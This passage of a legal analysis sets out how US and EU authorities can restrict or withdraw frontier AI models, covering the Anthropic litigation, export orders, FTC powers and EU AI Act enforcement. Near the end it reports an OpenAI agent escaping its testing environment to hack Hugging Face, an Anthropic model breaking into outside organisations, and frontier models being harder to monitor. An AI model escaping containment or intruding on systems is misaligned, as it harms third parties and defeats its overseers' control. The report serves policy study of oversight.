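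The order has little legal force. It cites no particular statute as authority for the framework, and section 3(c) states that it is not intended to authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme that no statute authorised. Some developers had already volunteered. According to the consultancy EY, the Commerce Department announced early-access agreements with several of them on 5 May.

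The dispute over whether this amounts to licensing began with GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events, together with the order against Anthropic two weeks before the limited release, make the framework voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

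The think tank is right that OpenAI was under pressure. A competitor had just lost its best product in one evening, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to whatever officials asked. But the think tank goes too far in calling the June export order a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). That clause means only that section 3 doesn't create a licensing power. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, and Commerce claimed to be using one of them.

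GPT-5.6 also came out before the framework existed, so the episode is better evidence of what officials can get by asking than of how the finished scheme works. In practice, OpenAI waited for permission without the protections that a licensing law normally gives an applicant, including published criteria and a right to appeal a refusal. A developer that refuses to follow the framework breaks no law, so the threat behind the framework is only as strong as the government's other powers.

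### Shutting a model out of government

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the department told the company to drop its limits on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

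The formal designation came on 3 March and rested on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agency heads a similar power. Under both, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 normally entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond first, but an agency head can postpone both for an urgent national security interest. All challenges under section 4713 must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring one case there and another in California.

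Neither statute lets an official take a model off the public market. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Hegseth's boycott, by contrast, could have affected the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon and offer Claude to their own customers, so if they had obeyed him literally, the public would have lost access to Claude through any outside cloud provider. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to issue such a broad order. Judge Rita Lin reviewed it anyway, because he had never withdrawn it and the department could enforce it by quietly giving work to other contractors.

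On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) went against the company on 25 September, by two votes to one. The rulings conflict partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system, which is hard to apply to an American company arguing openly about a contract. Section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" one, and Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao read "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with or without a bad motive. They found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing government tasks, and that a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed.

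Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 Act as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading covers any contractor willing to enforce a term that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, sides with Henderson in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin underrated the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system.

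The courts also stressed different facts. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the two remaining limits existed only in the contract. The refusals the government cited had happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the overseas operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. During the case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a mission and argued instead that the company might "poison" a later version. These findings weaken the case for calling Anthropic a threat, but they don't entirely resolve the D.C. Circuit's concern, because a model keeps its trained refusals wherever it runs.

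For now, the exclusion under section 4713 stands. The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to pause it, describing the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

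The Pentagon objected in March because Anthropic would not remove restrictions, whereas Commerce objected in June because somebody had got around them. A developer whose safeguards customers cannot switch off may satisfy one department and, under the D.C. Circuit's reading, become a supply-chain risk to another.

### Emergency economic powers

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President make companies accept government orders and fill them first. He was threatening to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which is the opposite of a suspension. Lin noted that this was inconsistent, because the Pentagon would have been declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before declaring it a danger.

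The Act also lets the President allocate services and facilities for national defence, but the argument that this includes reserving a model for approved users looks weak. The President must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before controlling its distribution in the civilian market, and access to software is not scarce in the ordinary sense. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the Act only to collect information, requiring developers to report large training runs and red-teaming results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

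The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is a more plausible way to stop a deployed model. Once the President declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can immediately block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. In 2024, the Commerce Department used rules based partly on this Act to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, later, from updating it. The department could probably treat a hosted Chinese model in much the same way. The Act gives the President much less power over an American model sold to Americans, though an order might still cut off the model's foreign customers.

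Congress also exempted "informational materials" from the Act, whatever their format. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on that exemption in 2020 to block Trump's orders against TikTok. A model's written answers seem to be informational materials, although the government would argue that working attack code is a tool. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs, so courts would probably read the text closely if a President tried to extend it to AI.

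### What the Federal Trade Commission can order

The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. An investigation normally takes months or years and ends in a settlement or a hearing. In urgent cases, the commission can ask a federal judge for a temporary order within days.

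Several past settlements required companies to destroy models:

- In 2021, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.
- In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children.
- In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete its customers' images and the algorithms built on them, and to stop using facial recognition for security for five years.

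The first two cases were about how a company had obtained its data, so they would not cover a dangerous model trained on lawful data. Rite Aid is the closer precedent. Its system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, and the FTC complained, among other things, that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. So the commission has already treated missing tests as part of an unfair practice and taken a system out of use as the remedy. But all three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could impose these terms on a company that contested them. A frontier developer would contest them, since deletion could destroy an investment of billions of dollars because of a flaw in a small part of the training data.

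The FTC has also reversed a ban on a tool that it had imposed because of what users might do. In 2024, it barred a company called Rytr from selling an AI service that wrote customer reviews, reasoning that people could use it to produce fake ones. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, finding that its complaint had not shown a violation.

The FTC has since turned to the frontier developers. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported in October that the commission had opened a consumer-protection investigation over the summer and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena does not by itself suspend a model, but the documents could support a deception case if they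 showed, for example, that a company had advertised strong safeguards while its own red team was easily defeating them.

### Asking a judge to stop a model

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer laws. California's Unfair Competition Law is among the broadest because it lets a judge forbid any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. San Francisco's city attorney used it in 2024 to sue the operators of websites that generated fake nude pictures of real people, and several of the sites went offline.

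Public Citizen and other nonprofits are using a similar law to ask a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

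The plaintiffs have a hard case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private parties must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court eased that rule in 2023 by accepting that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff time to fight the practice, so the nonprofits may well meet it. The remedy is a larger problem, because a judge would have to define "most advanced", supervise five companies, and explain why a court and not a legislature should decide. Even a complete victory might leave existing models online, since the plaintiffs are mainly asking the court to stop the development of new ones.

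The two best-known state laws on frontier AI do not let officials take a model down. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not provide a way to halt a model. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban, and the Act now relies on disclosure duties and fines. A state official who thinks a model is dangerous would therefore have to persuade a judge to halt it under a more general law.

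### Code, answers and the First Amendment

Courts apply the First Amendment most strictly to prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before it happens. AI developers' favorite precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that source code is expression because programmers read it to exchange ideas. The panel struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic has similar defects.

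*Bernstein* is a weak precedent, however. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The reasoning also depended on people being able to read source code, and nobody can read model weights that way. The decision would probably help the publisher of an open-weight model more than Anthropic, which sells access and publishes no weights. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a third upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. The government would defend suspending a model for its hacking ability in the same way.

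Two trial courts took different approaches in the same week of May 2025 to the separate question of whether a model's answers are speech. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over a false accusation of embezzlement generated by ChatGPT. The Georgia court applied the ordinary constitutional rules on defamation, including their protections for speakers, and OpenAI won. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. The federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds and would not hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

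The two rulings do not formally conflict, because the Georgia court did not need to decide whether a machine can speak and the Florida judge left the question open. The underlying dispute is over whose speech a model's answer would be. Developers say that they shape answers through training, as an editor shapes a newspaper, and that users have their own right to receive information. Critics reply that no human being chose the words or meant anything by them. Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when she asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful.

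Whether output counts as speech matters most when an official dislikes the opinions in a model's output. If it is speech, an order to suspend a model for being too "woke" would almost certainly fail, while an order aimed at working attack code might survive because its purpose is unrelated to ideas. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court let Congress force the sale or closure of a platform with 170 million American users because the government's concern was data collection by a foreign adversary. If output is not speech, the developer has no First Amendment defence against either suspension order.

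### Retaliation and the right to be heard

A developer can bring a retaliation claim without settling any of that, because the claim concerns the company's own public statements. The developer must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Lin and the D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic had met the first two requirements but disagreed about the third.

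The appeals court's reasoning, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, rests on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. Hegseth acted only after the talks broke down.

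Lin drew the opposite conclusion from many of the same events. Anthropic's contracts had included the limits for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute. The four-page memorandum supporting the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. The day after Hegseth signed it, the memorandum's author emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

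The D.C. Circuit's account explains well enough why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told private companies to stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic. However, that order was part of the California case, not the Washington one. Lin's finding of retaliation is more convincing for the wider set of measures. That finding would not easily apply to the June export order, because Commerce acted after a specific technical warning from Amazon.

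Informal pressure is harder to challenge than an order. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private businesses in order to punish or suppress speech. To rely on that ruling, a developer that delays a release because the White House asked would have to prove both that the request was a threat and that it targeted speech.

Due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing, may be the more useful limit on a suspension. The government normally has to tell a company what it is accused of and hear its answer before acting, unless there is an emergency. Lin found no emergency in March. She also thought a hearing would have mattered, because the Pentagon wrongly assumed in its memorandum that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a mission, and the company could have corrected this at once. The D.C. Circuit was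 satisfied that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it respond afterwards.

A newly discovered jailbreak justifies emergency action much better than a contract dispute does, and few judges would insist on a hearing first while people might be using the jailbreak to break into hospital systems. But the emergency justifies acting without a hearing only until one can be held. In June, Anthropic received a letter that gave no details of the security concern, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The government could probably defend the first few days of controls without showing Anthropic its evidence, but it would have much more trouble defending the rest.

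## When can the European Union restrict or withdraw a model?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a statute that expressly provides for taking a general-purpose AI model off the market. The statute, the EU AI Act of 2024, splits enforcement between the member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes this arrangement as a hybrid. National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are the finished products that people use. The Commission alone, through its AI Office, supervises the general-purpose models that these systems are built on.

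Every provider (usually the developer) of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of frontier models released in 2026 do not get this extra time.

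### From a question to a recall

In an FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the Office's formal powers for cases that dialogue does not resolve.

A formal case normally starts with a request for information. Under *Article 91*, in the Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents the Act makes it keep and for anything else needed to assess compliance. The request must give a deadline and warn of fines for false or misleading answers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple" request without penalty, although it may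 not give false answers. The AI Act has no optional kind of request, and under *Article 101* the Commission can fine a provider for failing to answer.

The Commission can then test the model itself under *Article 92* if the provider's answers were insufficient to assess compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. In the second case, the Office does not have to request documents first. It might act on an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside specialists to do the testing and may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

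*Article 93* contains the strongest powers. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with the basic duties on documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The article sets a threshold for asking a company to reduce a risk but none for asking it to withdraw a model. Read literally, it requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a company to add a safety filter, but not before the Commission can ask it to withdraw the model.

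A court would probably not go quite that far, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate. The Commission would have to explain why a filter or a partial restriction would not be enough. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier seems to accept this. He told journalists on 11 September that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But the word "extreme" does not appear in the legal article. The lack of a threshold is also useful, because if withdrawal depended on a finished evaluation, a provider could keep a dangerous model on sale by obstructing the evaluators.

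### Why "request", and what happens to a provider that refuses

"Request" is an odd verb for the Commission's power to have a model recalled. Under Article 79, which covers AI systems, national authorities "require" a company to correct or withdraw a dangerous system, and can ban it themselves if the company does too little. The Act gives no reason for the difference. It also uses "request" when the Commission seeks documents or access to models, so the drafters probably expected it to supervise companies that would mostly cooperate.

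Under Article 101, a provider can be fined for intentionally or negligently ignoring the request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph also gives a lower cap of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 as now in force sets the same cap for every kind of breach. Being based outside the EU gives a provider little protection, since it must appoint a representative inside the EU. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", even if the model turns out to be safe.

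A very rich company could decide to pay the fine and keep its model online. Article 93 does not let the Commission block a model by itself. Article 101 requires the Commission to set the size of periodic penalty payments carefully, and these grow with each day of disobedience, but it lists only fines among the penalties the Commission may impose. The Commission could presumably send a new request and fine the company again, but that would work slowly against a developer that expected to replace the model within six months.

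Most cases would probably end well before the Commission restricts or withdraws a model. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting measures under Article 93. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without any finding that they broke the law. For example, if evaluators found that a model helped novices write working attack code, the provider might promise a new safety classifier and monthly test results, and the model would stay on sale.

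This resembles the deal that ended the US controls on Fable 5, but Lutnick kept much more discretion to reimpose them. The Commission's procedural rules list the circumstances in which it may reopen a closed fining case, including broken commitments, ineffective measures, misleading information and a significant change in the systemic risk.

### How deep the evaluators may go

Those rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July. They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

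The Act itself mentions APIs and source code, and the regulation adds the model weights, the servers that host the model, and tools to inspect and change its internal state while it is running. The Commission may ask for any access that the provider's own employees have, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation. The provider must remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the test. This could mean switching off the safety classifiers so that evaluators can test what the model can do without them. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging, because the company could otherwise see which attacks the evaluators tried and patch only those.

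Such access would be a large change from the recent past. The EU asked for months to see Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reports. Companies can reasonably worry that copies of the weights might leak. The regulation requires outside experts to follow security protocols and declare their interests. The Commission must check their links to the provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

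An American company could also face conflicting demands from the US and the EU. If the US government reimposed the June export order during an EU evaluation, Anthropic might have to either break American export law or risk a European fine.

### The right to answer and to see the evidence

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It also gains the right, for the first time, to see the Commission's file.

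The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. In principle, a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the whole file unredacted, but none of them can be an employee of the provider. This protects rival companies that gave evidence, but it would be a problem in a dispute about a jailbreak, because the people best able to judge whether an attack works, and whether it gives an attacker anything new, are usually the engineers who built the safeguards. They would see the full evidence only if the Commission agreed to release a version to the company. Even so, a provider would learn much more than Anthropic did in June.

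The regulation grants these rights to a provider that faces a fine, but a provider can be asked to withdraw a model without facing one. Article 94 of the Act fills part of this gap by applying an older EU rule on dangerous products. Under that rule, a company gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent, in which case the authority must hear the company soon afterwards. The rule does not give the company access to the file.

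### Keeping a model off the market before a case begins

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation is the closest European equivalent to the June order. Before opening proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures against a provider, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act. The clause sets no maximum duration for these measures. The provider can see the file only after preliminary findings, so it could lose its European market for weeks before it had a right to read the evidence.

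The Commission probably could not give itself this power. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act sets out how to apply a law uniformly. The Court of Justice held in *Parliament v Commission* (2014) that such an act may not amend or supplement the law, even on minor points. The regulation cites two provisions of the AI Act as its basis. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) requires it to set arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine. Neither mentions interim measures. It is hard to describe an order made before any proceedings exist as an arrangement for conducting them, or the removal of a company's product from the market as a procedural safeguard.

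The EU's legislature has generally written the Commission's interim powers into the relevant statute, as it did in the 2003 competition regulation and the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Commission used the competition power this year to order Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants during an investigation (European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp* describes the order). It had opened the investigation in December 2025 and set out its objections in February 2026 before making the order, so even an urgent measure can take months.

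The Commission has two decent replies. First, it can already request withdrawal under Article 93 without meeting any stated threshold, so Article 5(3), which requires urgency and an apparent infringement, arguably limits an existing power. Second, it can cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice let it order interim measures in competition cases. The rules at the time did not mention such measures, but the Commission could not enforce those rules effectively without them.

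Both replies are hard to reconcile with the word "request" in Article 93. In *Camera Care*, the Commission already had the power to order companies to end an infringement, whereas Article 93 only lets it request action and fine a provider that doesn't comply. An interim order under Article 5(3) would bind the provider immediately. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying such an order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to argue that disobedience counts as a breach of the Act in general. The better view is that Article 5(3) goes beyond what the Act allows. If the Commission needed to act quickly, it would be safer to send an urgent request under Article 93, which the Act itself authorises.

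### Asking the EU courts to intervene

The EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Recital 169. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

A provider has two months to challenge a decision, normally before the General Court in Luxembourg. A Commission request to restrict or withdraw a model could probably be challenged too, although the Commission might argue that a request is not a decision. The courts look at whether an act has binding legal effects, and a provider can be fined for refusing the request.

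Going to court does not automatically pause the measure. The provider must ask the court's president for a suspension and show that its case has some merit, that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. In an emergency, the president can grant a short suspension before hearing the Commission. Unless lost sales threaten a company's survival, judges usually treat them as reparable because the company can claim damages later. A large developer shut out of Europe for a year might therefore not meet the test for irreparable harm, even though it would lose a great deal of money.

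Amazon's case under the Digital Services Act shows how hard it is to get a court to suspend an EU obligation. In 2023, the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of its advertisements, because the company could never take back confidential information once it was public. The Court of Justice reversed that order in March 2024. It accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law. The Commission would have an even stronger public-interest argument if a model could help people attack hospitals.

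A customer in Legion LegalTech's position would have less chance in Luxembourg than in Washington. Anyone other than a decision's addressee can generally challenge it only if it concerns them directly and individually, and losing a service that anyone can buy affects one customer in the same way as thousands of others.

### Models, systems and who polices them

*Article 79* lets national authorities act when an AI system such as ChatGPT, as distinct from a model such as GPT-6, endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority first checks whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country and must tell the other member states. The measure counts as justified if nobody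 objects within three months. If somebody objects, the Commission decides under *Article 81* whether every country restricts the system or the first one lifts its measure.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments moved some of this work to the AI Office through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office now has exclusive authority over two kinds of system: those whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Under the exceptions listed in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, national authorities keep authority over AI in products that have their own EU safety laws and over systems that courts, police, border guards and banks use.

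| Product | Who can act against it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The model behind Claude or ChatGPT | AI Office |
| ChatGPT itself, made by the model's developer | AI Office |
| An AI feature inside a very large search engine | AI Office |
| A start-up's tutoring app that runs on another company's model | National authority |
| An AI system in a medical device | National authority |

If the fault is in the model, a national authority can act only against the apps in its own area, one at a time. The Commission can withdraw the model itself, but then every app that depends on it loses access.

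The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over systems than it has over models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes new articles on inspections, binding commitments, fines and periodic penalty payments. The Commission published draft procedural rules for these cases in October. A developer that ignores an order about its chatbot may therefore face penalties that grow daily, while the fine for ignoring a request about the underlying model is capped.

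National authorities have little to enforce under Article 79 for now, because the Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. To act before then, an authority would mostly have to show a prohibited practice or a breach of the transparency rules. The national regulators that have blocked chatbots so far used privacy law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

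The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

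During the summer, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. An Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public (Foo, 2026).

Accounts of what the Commission did next are not entirely consistent. Cornelißen, relying on the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the August requests went mainly to companies without informal contacts with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,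 Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office may have written to these two companies later than to the others.

By late November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter from three organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The letter urges EU leaders to support the Commission in any enforcement, up to and including fines and removing models from the market.

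Published sources up to early December 2026 show no withdrawal, recall or interim measure against a general-purpose model under the Act. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the companies had given it access, and no one has reported that the testing was part of a formal evaluation under Article 92.

Staffing limits and the risk of American retaliation make a quick withdrawal unlikely. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph considers the safety unit too small for its task. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under another law, and removing an American company's best model would be a far greater provocation.

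### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the summer's incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. They have a good textual argument, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. If the model that hacked Hugging Face was still unreleased, it was arguably not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act.

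The exclusion ends when the model goes on sale, so each model's release date matters. A company that runs a security test on a model it already sells cannot rely on the exclusion. The research exemption in Article 2 of the Act also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines that phrase as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so the Commission probably could not apply it to agents that escaped a laboratory test, even though they reached real companies' computers.

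The Commission can ask its questions whether or not the Act applied on the day of the accident. A provider that has released a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and a break-in during testing is obvious evidence of what the model might do later. In its November questions about changes to risk assessment and security, the Commission treats the accident as evidence about the provider's present compliance.

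A withdrawal would not have prevented either accident if the model was unreleased at the time. Article 93 lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model that is on the market, but developers keep some of the most capable models on their own systems for months before selling access to them.

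## Which AI services have been blocked under privacy, online safety and content laws?

National authorities blocked chatbots before the AI Act gave anyone power over models. Italy's data protection authority did so in 2023, and communications regulators in Southeast Asia followed in January 2026 because of fake sexual images. Their orders applied to services, meaning an app, a website or a company's use of personal data.

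| Service and country | Authority and legal ground | Time to the block | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority; EU privacy law | 10 days after a data leak | About four weeks | OpenAI gave users more information and control over their data |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Data protection authority; EU privacy law | 2 days after the first questions | The order has no end date | – |
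| DeepSeek app downloads, South Korea, 2025 | Personal Information Protection Commission; privacy law | Within weeks of the launch | Ten weeks | DeepSeek revised its privacy policy |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Communications ministry; rules for online services | 10 days after the images began to spread | Three weeks | X made written commitments |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications commission; law on obscene content | 8 days after the first notice | 12 days | X confirmed new safeguards |

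### Shutting a chatbot with privacy law

Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets national authorities limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. The article does not mention AI, but a chatbot cannot run without personal data, since each prompt comes from an account or an internet address and people type in details about their health and families. So a company that is banned from processing data about people in Italy cannot offer them a chatbot.

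The Italian authority, usually called the Garante, first used this power against a chatbot in February 2023, when it blocked Replika, a companion app, over risks to children. On 20 March, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened a case after press reports, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), and its president signed an order on 30 March. Il Foglio (2023) described this as an exceptional emergency procedure, in which the president acts alone and the order lapses unless the full board confirms it within a month. Beyond the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages.

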